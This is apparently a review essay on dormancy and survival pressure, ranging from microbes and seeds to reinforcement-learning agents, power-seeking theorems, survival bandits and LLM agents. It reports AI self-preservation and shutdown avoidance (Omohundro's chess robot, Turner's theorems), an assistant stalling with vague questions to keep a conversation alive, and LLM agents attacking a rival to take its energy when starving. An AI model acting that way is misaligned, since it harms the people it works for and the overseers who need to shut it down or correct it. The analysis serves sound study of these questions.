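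Chanda (2025), in *The Effect of Sporadic Dormancy on Adaptation under Natural Selection*, simulated a search in which dormant members could not reproduce. Each member was a string of ones and zeros, and the population's fitness was the share of positions at which its common inherited code matched a fixed target. When members started out poorly adapted, fitness after 100 generations was 15.6% without dormancy and 68.4% with 90% of members dormant at any time. Without dormancy, bad traits spread early and variety soon ran out. When members started out well adapted, dormancy reduced final fitness from 94% to 88% because it kept most of the good members from contributing.

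Chanda set the dormant share in advance, so the results show that dormancy can help a search as a whole, but they don't show that selection would make its members dormant. Blath and Tóbiás (2020), in *Invasion and Fixation of Microbial Dormancy Traits under Competitive Pressure*, prove that in their model of a stable but crowded environment, a type whose ability to go dormant slows its reproduction can take over if crowding triggers the dormancy, but never if cells become dormant at a constant random rate.

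Agents can also accumulate because nobody switches them off, and this selects for surviving to a given date. Suppose a company runs 50 active agents and 50 inactive ones, and shuts down any agent that causes trouble. If it shuts down 5% of the active agents and 1% of the inactive ones each month, about 15 active and 39 inactive agents will remain after two years. The inactive share will have risen from half to almost three quarters, even though no agent has learned anything. If the company also shut down agents for being useless, inactivity might no longer be the safer option.

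This filter can't create new strategies because it only selects from a fixed set of agents. Most of the survivors lasted by doing nothing. If the company uses them as the starting point for new agents, their habits can spread and accumulate further changes, which can produce new strategies.

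## Intermittent dormancy: cues, hunger and when to wake

An agent with a safe resting place may still have to leave it to eat. Its best policy is then to rest most of the time and go out only when necessary, like the robot that recharged its battery in the sun. Choosing when to go out is difficult because the agent starves if it waits too long and takes needless risks if it goes out too often.

### Hunger

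Suppose a full reserve lasts an agent for 100 steps of rest, and resting carries no risk except starvation. Foraging has a hazard of 0.02 per step. The agent eats while it forages, and ten steps of foraging refill an empty reserve.

An agent that rests until it starves lasts 100 steps. One that forages all the time lasts 1/0.02 = 50 steps on average. A much better policy is to rest until the reserve is almost empty, forage for ten steps and then rest again. The agent survives each trip with probability 0.98^10, or 0.8171. A trip takes 9.15 steps on average, slightly less than ten because the agent sometimes dies before the end. Starting from a full reserve, its average lifetime L therefore satisfies

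L = 100 + 9.15 + 0.8171L

so L = 109.15/0.1829, or about 597 steps.

This agent can die only outside, so it forages for an average of 50 steps, the same as an agent that never rests. It rests for the other 547 steps, about 92% of its life, yet lives six times as long as an agent that is always inactive.

Going out earlier would not help here, where the agent always finds food. If it left with its reserve half full and topped it up in five steps, it would last only about 570 steps, because it would die with food left over. Suppose instead that every step, inside or outside, uses one unit of a 100-unit reserve, and that each step the agent survives outside has a 10% chance of turning up a meal that refills the reserve. An agent that sets out with ten units left then lasts about 237 steps on average. The best level is 30 units, which gives about 415 steps, because a search takes ten steps on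 average but some take longer.

An episode cap can remove the reason to forage. A full reserve lasts 100 steps, so if the run is capped at 100 steps or fewer, an agent that starts full is certain to reach the cap by resting, and foraging only adds a risk of dying first. A designer who trained agents in such runs would see them rest and couldn't tell whether they would forage when hungry. Starting some runs with the reserve nearly empty would restore the reason to forage.

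A low discount factor doesn't have the same effect. At the start of a run, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 places almost no value on anything after step 100. But when its reserve is nearly empty, starvation is a step away, so foraging is worthwhile even for a very impatient agent.

### Choosing when to be active

Timing can matter even if the total amount of activity is fixed. *The evolution of sleep is inevitable* (Field and Bonsall, 2018) compares populations that are always active with populations that alternate between rest and extra activity. The two do equally well on average if birth and death rates are constant, but an alternating population can grow faster if the rates vary.

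In the simplest case, the death rate is a constant D and the birth rate varies as B(1 + cos t). A constantly active population grows at an average rate of B − D. If activity follows the same cycle as the birth rate, the average rises to 1.5B − D, because the population is most active when the birth rate is highest.

The result shows only that some schedule of rest beats constant activity, a narrower claim than the title suggests. A population on the opposite schedule, resting when births come easily, would grow at only 0.5B − D. To gain from resting, an organism or agent needs some way of telling when to be active.

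### Switching at random or on a signal

Like the bacteria described earlier, an organism can switch into and out of dormancy spontaneously (at random) or responsively (going dormant in bad conditions and waking in good ones). It can also use anticipatory switching, going dormant in good conditions because bad ones usually follow.

Blath and colleagues derived growth rates for these strategies. They gave every population the same average number of offspring per active individual, so that only the mix of active and dormant offspring differed.

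The table shows long-run growth factors per generation, calculated with their formulas for an example in which good and bad generations are equally common. An active cell leaves four offspring in a good generation and an average of 0.2 in a bad one, and 90% of dormant cells survive each generation. The spontaneous switchers make half their offspring dormant, and half of their surviving dormant cells wake in each generation.

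| Strategy | Conditions change 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dormancy | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Responsive | 1.63 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Anticipatory | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.63 |

Responsive switchers lose out every time conditions change. They are still active in the first bad generation, and in the first good generation the dormant cells only wake up and don't yet reproduce. These losses matter little if conditions last ten generations on average, but if conditions change almost every generation, the cells are nearly always in the wrong state.

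Anticipatory switching needs no foresight because it uses the same signal as responsive switching, the current conditions, but responds in the opposite way. When conditions have a 90% chance of changing, a good generation reliably predicts a bad one. At 50%, current conditions can't be used to predict the next generation's, and only the spontaneous switchers grow.

Lennon and colleagues describe the same pattern for a range of parameters, with responsive switching doing best in slowly changing environments, anticipatory switching in very rapidly changing ones and spontaneous switching in between. If conditions are good most of the time, a population does better without dormancy, and if they are nearly always bad, every strategy fails. Real organisms can mix strategies. According to Blath and colleagues, some dormant cells of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* seem to wake at random and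 others in response to cues.

A cell that responds to a false alarm by going dormant can miss many chances to reproduce. Lennon and colleagues note that a *Bacillus* cell takes about eight hours to build a spore and can't reverse the process once it has committed. In good conditions, a cell that divides every 20 minutes could leave about ten million descendants in that time.

These comparisons concern growth, whereas Shafigh and Tyrpak (2025), in *Responsive dormancy of a spatial population among a moving trap*, considered survival alone. In their model, an individual and a single trap move at random over a grid, and the trap can kill the individual when they meet. Individuals do not reproduce, and dormant ones do not move and cannot die. Responsive individuals can go dormant only when they meet the trap and wake only after it has moved away.

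Responsive dormancy always improves the long-run chance of survival compared with no dormancy. But for individuals on a line that go dormant very readily, it beats spontaneous dormancy only if dormant individuals wake quickly enough. This is probably because spontaneous switchers that wake slowly spend most of their lives dormant, when nothing can kill them. If dormancy is perfectly safe and only survival counts, spending more time dormant can help more than timing dormancy well.

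### What an unreliable cue is worth

Law and Xue describe an extension of Cohen's model in which seeds receive a cue about the coming year. The best germination fraction then depends on the cue, and the logarithm of the growth factor rises by the amount of information that the cue carries about the year. (This holds exactly as long as some seeds germinate and some stay dormant after either cue.)

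Suppose the seeds of the example plant in Cohen's model receive a forecast that is right in 80% of years. After a forecast of a good year, the chance of a good year is 80%, and Cohen's formula gives a germination fraction of 0.78. After a forecast of a bad year, the fraction is 0.12. The population then grows by 91% a year, compared with 57% without the forecast.

Some seeds should stay dormant even after a good forecast. If they all germinated, the first wrong forecast would wipe out the population.

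| Accuracy of forecast | Germination after good forecast | Germination after bad forecast | Yearly growth factor | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.60 | 2% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.12 | 1.91 | 18% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.01 | 2.27 | 31% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 48% |

The last column is the share of its seeds that the population could give up every year in exchange for the forecast and still grow as fast as without it. A forecast that is right 60% of the time barely helps. Sensing takes resources, because an organism has to build and run receptors and the molecules that carry their signals. The organism may also respond only after conditions have changed again.

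A single agent can't hedge by sending out part of itself, but it can still gain from an unreliable signal. Suppose the hungry agent with the ten-step trips has two feeding grounds, and on each trip one has a hazard of 1% per step and the other 3%. If the agent picks at random, it lasts about 609 steps on average. With a signal that identifies the safer ground 80% of the time, it lasts about 848. The signal would be worth following even if the sensor used so much energy that a full reserve lasted only 70 steps of rest instead of 100.

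A population can test conditions while risking only a few of its members. Under the "scout hypothesis", which Lennon and colleagues describe, a few dormant microbes wake at random. If conditions are bad, these scouts die or go dormant again. If conditions are good, they release signals that wake the others. A lone agent has no scouts, so it has to take the risk itself.

Seeds can also use their own age as a cue. Law and Xue simulated an environment in which bad years came in runs of about five. Seeds that sprouted during a bad run left no offspring, so the ages of the surviving seeds became correlated with the stage of the run. The best strategy was to stay dormant for about as long as a bad run usually lasted. The population grew faster when germination could depend on more years of a seed's age, but the benefit levelled off after about five years. This cue needs no sensor, but it works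 only if good and bad years come in patterns, because otherwise a seed's age is unrelated to the next year's weather.

### Spore Life

Even very brief dormancy can protect a population. *A game of life with dormancy* (Nevermann, Gros and Lennon, 2024) adds spores to Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. In the original game, a live cell survives only if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

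In the new version, Spore Life, a cell with just one active neighbour becomes a dormant spore instead of dying. The spore wakes when it has two or three active neighbours. Until then, it survives each step with a fixed probability. Switching is therefore responsive, with the number of active neighbours as the cue.

On a 30-by-30 grid, populations without spores died out after an average of at most 500 steps. When spores had a 40% chance of surviving each step, the average was at least 25,000 steps. (The researchers also counted a population as extinct if only isolated patterns that stood still or repeated themselves were left.)

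Nevermann and colleagues had expected this to require a large stock of long-lived spores, but the average spore lasted less than 1.5 steps, however good its chances of survival. Even on a much larger grid, spores never filled more than about 8% of the squares. Most new active cells came from ordinary births, not waking spores.

Short dormancy is probably enough because the danger is local and brief. A cell that is isolated now may have new neighbours a step later, whereas a desert seed may have to wait years for rain. A spore also needs only two active neighbours to become active, while a dead square needs three, so some of the benefit may come from easier births rather than protection. However, wakings with two neighbours made up at most about a tenth of births.

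### Learning a daily rhythm

A learning agent can acquire an internal clock. Labash, Stelzer and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a 40-step day, half light and half dark, in *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The agent earned 1 point for each item of food and lost 2.5 points for every step away from home at night. It could see whether it was light but not how much daylight remained. The walk home from the feeding area took at least four steps, so the agent had to leave before dark to avoid the penalty.

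The trained agent usually left home at or soon after dawn and returned by nightfall or within four steps of it. It could have done this by counting steps from each dawn, so Labash and colleagues tested it in permanent light. The agent still left the feeding area about once every 40 steps, which shows that its neural network had developed a rhythm of its own.

They also simulated jet lag by making one day or night ten steps longer. The agent left the feeding area too early the next day, but within three days it was back in step with the light, without retraining. In permanent darkness the rhythm was less dependable, appearing at some stages of training but not at others.

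This agent could not die. The reward for food gave it a reason to go out, and the night penalty gave it a reason to rest. With only the penalty, staying at home all day would have scored as well as any other policy.

### Hungry agents

Yoshida tested the logarithmic survival reward on an agent that could starve. The agent lived on a three-by-three grid with one food item and one poison item. Its battery lost one unit per step whatever it did, and food added five. The agent was safest with 60 units, and its chance of surviving a step fell to 67% at 40 or 80 units. An agent that never ate would have about an even chance of dying within 13 steps.

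Agents that acted at random survived for at most about 25 steps. The learning agent lived longer because it ate regularly, avoided the poison and kept its battery near 60 units. It learned to do this without ever receiving a positive reward for eating. Hunger can therefore make an agent active even if its only objective is to survive.

A larger reserve makes the need for food less urgent, which can make learning harder. In *EDEN* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an agent in a simulated wilderness has to hunt for meat and collect water. The "life-limit" is the maximum level of both its food and its water, and an agent that does nothing lives for exactly that many steps. Among agents trained with limits of 50, 100 and 150, those with higher limits had longer but more erratic lifetimes.

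Chen and colleagues conclude that a higher limit makes survival easier. But part of the increase in survival time is automatic, because an agent that does nothing lives three times as long with a limit of 150 as with a limit of 50. A fairer measure would be how far each agent outlives its own limit.

They also compared a reward at every step, a reward for eating or drinking, and a single penalty at death. The choice made little difference with a limit of 100 but a large difference with a limit of 300, where the reward at every step worked best. One would expect this if a large reserve delays the consequences of failing to eat, since a learner then has trouble connecting its death with decisions it made hundreds of steps earlier.

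Some agents never learn to look for food. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to find food and avoid poison in a three-dimensional field. The reward at each frame of the simulation was the agent's satiety, a number from 0 to 100 that fell at a constant rate. An agent that did nothing lasted 200 frames, and some agents with small neural networks ended up doing nothing. Agents with larger networks and the same reward lived longer, so this inactivity was a failure of learning rather than the best policy.

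Sokoloski and colleagues gave other agents in the experiment a direct reading of their satiety. These agents learned to wait when they were nearly full, often stopping in front of food and eating it later, so they wasted less. They spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents without the reading, and they included the longest-lived agents. Networks with a memory could estimate their satiety without the reading, but they didn't learn to act on the estimate by pausing.

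A more recent experiment shows how an agent can move past early inactivity. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid with roaming cows, lakes and predators. The agent gets 0.1 points at each step. It gains another 0.1 for each of health, food, drink and energy above half its maximum, and loses 0.1 for each below half. An agent in poor condition can therefore lose points by staying alive, which can't happen with an ordinary alive bonus.

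Early in training, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds of training, they abruptly began to travel further and to balance food against water. Expert agents ate about once every 95 steps and slept for roughly a quarter of the time, typically in corners, where they met fewer predators. They had to sleep because only sleep restored energy, but they had to learn when and where to do it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at behaviour as well as scores, and the scores only partly showed the change from waiting to foraging.

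Resting doesn't save energy for Yoshida's agent or for those of Sokoloski and colleagues, so neither experiment could produce true dormancy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an experiment with predators and prey in which every action uses energy. Low energy would make the agent's actions weaker or less predictable, and eating would restore energy without earning reward. One planned measurement is the energy level at which the agent sets off towards prey and keeps going. The plan also includes switching off the effects of low energy and replacing the prey with stationary food, because an agent might chase moving prey for reasons unrelated to hunger.

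Researchers could compare the measured level with a calculated optimum, like the 30 units in the example with uncertain meals. The optimum would probably be higher in the proposed experiment, since an agent that waits until it is weak has a harder time catching anything.

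## Threats, rivals and low reserves: when survival requires action

Like hunger, danger can force an agent to leave its resting place, for example when its shelter is slowly collapsing or a rival is about to eat its food. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to find such reasons to act almost everywhere. They predict that an agent that needs to survive will defend itself and gather resources, whereas the four premises about inactivity imply that it will do nothing. The two predictions differ because they result from using different numbers in the same calculation.

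### The argument for self-defence

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the argument with a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. Omohundro warns that the robot will behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers are very careful.

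*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes resources and information as clear ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals. When the goal is survival, resources help only if they lower the hazard later, and collecting them may be dangerous now. An agent with only this goal is therefore not necessarily more likely to fight and hoard than the chess robot, which needs to survive only so that it can play.

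### When protection pays

Suppose an agent is resting under a damaged roof, with a hazard of 0.001 per step. It could spend 50 steps mending the roof at a hazard of 0.002 per step, then rest at a hazard of 0.0001.

If it just rests, the capped-lifetime formula gives its average lifetime. If it mends the roof first, its average lifetime under a cap of T steps is

(1 − 0.998^50)/0.002 + 0.998^50 × (1 − 0.9999^(T − 50))/0.0001

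The first term covers the 50 steps of work. The second is the average time spent resting afterwards, multiplied by the 90.5% chance of surviving the work.

| Episode cap | Average lifetime if it only rests | Average lifetime if it mends the roof first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 95.2 | 92.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 632 | 868 |
| No cap | 1,000 | 9,095 |

With a cap of 100 steps, the run ends before the safer roof has made up for the risk of mending it. Mending gives the longer average lifetime when the cap is 186 steps or more, as it is with a cap of 1,000.

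Adding up the hazards shows why. The work adds 0.001 to the hazard for 50 steps, or 0.05 in total. Afterwards the agent saves 0.0009 per step, so it recovers the cost in about 56 steps. For small hazards, the general rule is

payback time ≈ steps of work × extra hazard per step / hazard saved per step

From step 106 on, an agent that mended its roof is more likely to be alive than one that only rested. By step 1,000, the mending agent has an 82% chance of being alive, compared with 37% for the resting agent. Mending takes longer to produce a higher average lifetime because the average also counts the steps lost to early deaths.

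If the resting place is already perfectly safe, work cannot reduce later risk, so it never makes up for the danger it adds. If work is no more dangerous than rest, there is no added risk to make up for, and the time needed to do so is zero. These two extremes correspond to the arguments for inactivity and self-defence, respectively. In the roof example, resting has the lower hazard at every step, but it leaves the roof unmended, so the premise that resting leaves later prospects no worse is false.

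Discounting has a similar effect to a cap. Without a cap, mending scores slightly higher than resting at a discount factor of 0.99 (92.0 against 91.0), but slightly lower at 0.98 (46.9 against 47.7).

The calculation also shows when the agent should stop working. Suppose a second 50-step job would cut the hazard tenfold again, to 0.00001. The work would now add 0.0019 to the hazard per step and afterwards remove only 0.00009 per step, so the agent would need about 1,056 steps to offset the added risk. Under a cap of 1,000, it should mend the roof once and then rest. Without a cap, a job of this length and danger is worth doing if it removes about a tenth of the remaining hazard. An agent with no deadline could therefore keep adding protection for a very long time if it kept finding jobs that good.

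### Gathering resources without risk

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the resource argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into separate regions. An agent chooses actions in each region, and some actions require or produce resources. The agent's score depends on the final state of the regions, though the agent may be indifferent to what happens in some of them.

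Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that gains resources and never uses any up permanently. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. They prove that an agent doing nothing productive in a region it is indifferent to can add a cheap lunch there without lowering its score, as long as the lunch needs only spare resources. They conclude that a powerful agent will interfere with regions where people live unless it values the state of those regions.

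The proof shows only that gathering doesn't lower the score. The agent has a reason to gather if its best plan needs the extra resources. Gathering in this model also can't destroy the agent, so the model leaves out the extra hazard that makes resting better in the roof example. It fits an agent that can collect resources safely well, but we can learn little from it about one that has to leave a shelter to get them.

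### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what the best policy looks like for most possible reward functions. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

Suppose an agent can go to any one of 100 states and stay there for ever, and one of the states is being shut down. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, it should go to the state with the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in only 1% of the possible ways to distribute the 100 rewards among the states, so the other 99% give the agent a reason to avoid it. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument, which also covers environments with chance events.

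The agents in this example avoid shutdown, but each one just goes to its favourite state and stays there. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. Their theorem implies that most such robots won't settle in that spot, but they could still idle somewhere else. So even under the theorem that people cite for power-seeking, an agent can survive and be inactive.

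The theorem also adds little for an agent with a survival objective, because we already know its reward function. If every state except shutdown gives one point per step, the agent obviously avoids shutdown, but it has no preference among the other states unless some are more dangerous.

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, though they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. The roof example supports part of the conjecture, since an agent with no deadline has the most to gain from protection. But the conjecture also requires that accumulating resources keeps lowering the hazard.

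Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the step from these theorems to human disempowerment. One objection is that the claim that an agent will avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that it will seek control over humanity. People find money useful for almost everything, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent whose only goal is survival has no other values to restrain it. It may still stop gathering, like the agent with one mended roof, if getting more protection would add more risk than it removes.

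Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions bears more directly on inactivity. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents harmless by giving them access to it. If that seems implausible because Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is also a poor guide to what agents will do outside Dreamland.

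Thorstad also argues that we learn little about any particular agent from shuffling rewards, because an agent pursues the rewards it actually has. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. For a survival objective, what matters is how dangerous each option is in the agent's environment.

### Rivals

Other agents can make waiting riskier. If a rival has a 2% chance of eating a nearby meal at each step, an agent that waits 90 steps, until its reserve is nearly empty, will find the meal still there only 16% of the time.

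In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a shared world where their only reward was one point for each step they stayed alive. At each step, an agent could move one square or stay put, and in some experiments it could also attack. Agents had to find food and water. Water never ran out, but a square without food had only a 2.5% chance per step of growing more.

On a fixed map, agents explored more when there were more of them. Suarez and colleagues say the agents learned to explore only because the others gave them a reason to spread out. The difference was much less clear on randomly generated maps, where groups of every size explored well. When the researchers put separately trained groups into the same world, agents from larger groups consistently lived longer. Groups trained with combat also easily beat groups that had only learned to forage.

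An inactive agent in this world would have starved even without rivals. The experiments therefore show that competition changes how agents forage, but they don't show whether rivals alone could make an agent leave a safe place.

*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) reports some average lifetimes from a later version. Agents received a reward of −1 for dying and zero otherwise. The paper compares agents that learned their behaviour with agents that followed hand-written rules, each kind living among copies of itself.

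| Population | Average lifetime on small maps | Average lifetime on large maps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned foragers | 132 steps | 356 steps |
| Learned fighters | 52 steps | 57 steps |
| Hand-written foragers | 252 steps | 3,224 steps |
| Hand-written fighters | 77 steps | 426 steps |

Fighters died much sooner than foragers. The learned fighters killed about one other agent each on the small maps, so fighting probably caused most of their deaths. But in tournaments against mixed opponents, the learned fighter was rated 1,150 and the hand-written forager 900, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 95% of the time. An agent can gain by fighting even though everyone would live longer if nobody fought.

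Purposeful activity also helped survival on small maps. Hand-written foragers lived for 252 steps with their exploration routine and 224 without it. Agents that wandered at random lasted only 29 steps. None of the agents stood still, so these results can't show how much worse standing still would have been.

### Dormancy under competition

Competition can also favour inactivity if an inactive organism is harder to harm. Blath and Tóbiás give an exact condition under which crowding lets a dormant type of microbe take over.

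Ordinary cells reproduce at rate λ₁ and die of natural causes at rate μ. Competition from crowding also kills cells. Once births and deaths balance, each cell dies from competition at rate λ₁ − μ. A single mutant then appears, which reproduces at a lower rate, λ₂. When competition would kill an ordinary cell, the mutant instead becomes dormant with probability p. Dormant cells don't compete or reproduce. They wake at rate σ and die at rate δ.

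A dormant cell wakes before it dies with probability σ/(σ + δ). The mutant type can take over if the reproduction it gives up is smaller than the rate at which it escapes competition and later wakes:

λ₁ − λ₂ < p(λ₁ − μ) × σ/(σ + δ)

The mutants must also be able to survive by themselves (λ₂ > μ), which follows from the condition.

Suppose ordinary cells reproduce at rate 2, natural deaths occur at rate 1, and a mutant escapes half of the deaths from competition by going dormant. If dormant cells never die, the mutant can invade if it reproduces at a rate above 1.5. If dormant cells die half as fast as they wake, the threshold rises to about 1.67.

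Even a mutant that meets the condition may die before it reproduces. With a reproduction rate of 1.8 and perfectly safe dormancy, the model's equations give a single mutant a one in six chance of taking over a large population, in which case the ordinary cells die out.

Competition-triggered dormancy works because some individuals that would otherwise have died go dormant instead. The slower-reproducing type shrinks on average whenever it is active, so random dormancy can slow its decline but not reverse it.

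Blath and Tóbiás's model assumes that rivals can't harm a dormant cell. In Neural MMO, by contrast, an agent that stands still can be attacked and keeps using up its food and water. Whether competition favours inactivity therefore depends on how well inactivity protects the agent. Blath and Tóbiás also study how a type of cell spreads, so their result doesn't imply that dormancy would maximise one agent's lifetime.

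### When the reserve is also the score

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses a model called a survival bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In the survival version, the agent tries to maximise its total reward, but the rewards also feed a budget, and the agent stops running when the budget runs out.

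If the agent has budget b and its next reward is R, its new budget is

b + max(−b, R)

A gain adds to the budget in full, but the agent can't lose more than it has. If it has 10 points and loses 100, its recorded loss is only 10, and the run ends. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, after the rule that protects a company's owners from its debts. The agent's total expected reward is its average limited reward now plus what it can expect to earn later if it survives.

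In one example, an AI assistant is helping someone with a difficult problem. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation when it reaches zero. The assistant has three options:

- A vague request for more detail always earns 1 point.
- A moderate answer earns 10 points with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7.
- A very detailed answer earns 10 points with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

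Asking a vague question is the inactive option. It makes no progress on the problem, but it can never end the conversation. If the assistant's only goal were to keep the conversation going, it could ask for more detail forever. It gives answers because they bring more reward than vague questions do.

Limited liability changes the averages. The table shows what each option is worth to the assistant in the last round.

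| Satisfaction before the last round | Vague question | Moderate answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

When satisfaction is 10, the assistant chooses the detailed answer because losing 100 is no worse for it than losing 10. It gambles this way in the last round whenever satisfaction is below 50.

If many rounds remain, a low budget has the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant expects to earn 1,400 points in the rest of the conversation. A 5% risk of ending it is an expected loss of 70 points, far more than the detailed answer gains over the vague question in one round. The assistant therefore asks vague questions at first and builds up satisfaction slowly. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' calculations, it stopped choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. This inactivity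 is temporary, because the assistant switches to moderate answers once satisfaction is high enough.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove a general condition under which the agent plays safe. It compares the worst future that could follow the safe option with the best that could follow any other. The agent chooses the safe option if

survival advantage ≥ (reward given up now + best future value − worst future value)/best future value

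The survival advantage of playing safe is the increase in the agent's chance of getting through the present round. Suppose the future is worth between 1,360 and 1,400 points, depending on the agent's budget, and an agent that plays safe gives up 8 points now. A survival advantage of 3.4 percentage points is then enough for the agent to play safe. It may also play safe when the advantage is smaller, because this threshold is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the safe option.

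A coin game shows the switch from gambling to safety exactly. A player starts with $1. In each round she can take a certain $1 or flip a fair coin to win or lose $10. The flip would be worth nothing on average if she had to pay her losses in full, but because she has only $1 to lose, it is worth $4.50.

If she takes the certain dollar in all T rounds, she finishes with 1 + T dollars. If she flips once and then plays safe, she finishes with 10 + T dollars half the time and nothing otherwise. The two strategies have the same average when T is 8. Checking every possible strategy gives the same limit on when flipping can help, so with nine or more rounds she should never flip the coin. With three rounds, flipping first gives her an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 if she takes the dollar first.

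With a large enough budget, neither effect matters. If the budget can cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round, the agent can't go bankrupt before the end, so it chooses the option with the highest average reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove this in their first lemma. The budget needed falls as the end approaches.

| | Low budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Many rounds left | Plays safe | Chooses the highest average reward |
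| Few rounds left | Gambles | Chooses the highest average reward |

One summary sentence in the paper links large budgets to greater caution, which fits poorly with this lemma. The closing discussion is consistent with the lemma and links caution to long horizons and low budgets.

These results assume that there is only one resource and that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly. A real assistant would have to guess how close someone was to ending the conversation, and a wrong guess could make it gamble or stall at the wrong time.

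### Paying for the safe choice

Limited liability can put an agent in conflict with the person or company it works for. An assistant that ruins a conversation stops losing points, but its bad answer may still harm the user. A trading agent's run may end in a bankruptcy that leaves its owner in debt.

A larger penalty for disastrous answers doesn't work when the budget is low. If satisfaction is at 10, the assistant loses only 10 points whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding a safe alternative. In the last round of the example, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral outcome would make the vague question more attractive than either answer.

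They prove that a suitable bonus exists if one option's possible outcomes don't overlap with those of the option the designer wants to prevent. The vague question meets this condition, since only it leads to a neutral outcome. The moderate and detailed answers can both satisfy the user, so a bonus for satisfaction would reward both. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that without the vague question, a designer couldn't rule out the disastrous outcome at low budgets. (Strictly, the designer could still favour the moderate answer by rewarding mild dissatisfaction, which only that answer causes, but few designers would want to.)

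A longer planning horizon also discourages gambling, because the agent would lose more future rounds by dying. The smaller the safe option's survival advantage, the more rounds the designer has to add to produce this effect.

But rewarding safety can encourage inactivity. If the bonus for a neutral outcome applied at every level of satisfaction, a vague question would always earn more than 9 points while a moderate answer would average 7, so the assistant would never answer. The bonus can depend on the budget, so the designer can avoid this by giving it only when satisfaction is low.

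## Language-model agents under survival pressure

A language model is a program trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Researchers turn one into an agent by describing a situation to it, asking it for an action, carrying out that action and describing the result. Several groups have recently put such agents in settings where they can starve, go bankrupt or face shutdown.

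In nearly all these experiments, the model had finished training before the experiment began, so lasting longer did not change how it would behave in later runs. The results therefore show how existing models respond to danger, not how selection for survival time would change them. The one exception selected among agents' written instructions but left the model unchanged.

### Poison, hunger and standing still

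In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources worth 50 units each. An agent used 1 unit per step if it stayed put and 2 if it moved, and it died when its energy ran out. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agent to survive.

In one test, researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. They added that it would have to cross a poison area and that "if you step on a poison zone, you will die soon". A control version offered a safe route. The researchers also counted hesitations, meaning sideways moves and other actions near the edge of the poison that didn't take the agent north.

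In another test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, in an environment with no food. Each agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take the other's.

| Model | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison route | Hesitations, poison route | Attacked when starving | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 11.0 | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% | 11.3 | 0% | 0% |
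| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% | 10.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 1.7 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 1.2 | 50% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't say how many trials they ran. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so they probably ran six trials for each model in each condition. With so few trials, one model's drop from six successes to two could be due to chance, but three models dropped by exactly that much.

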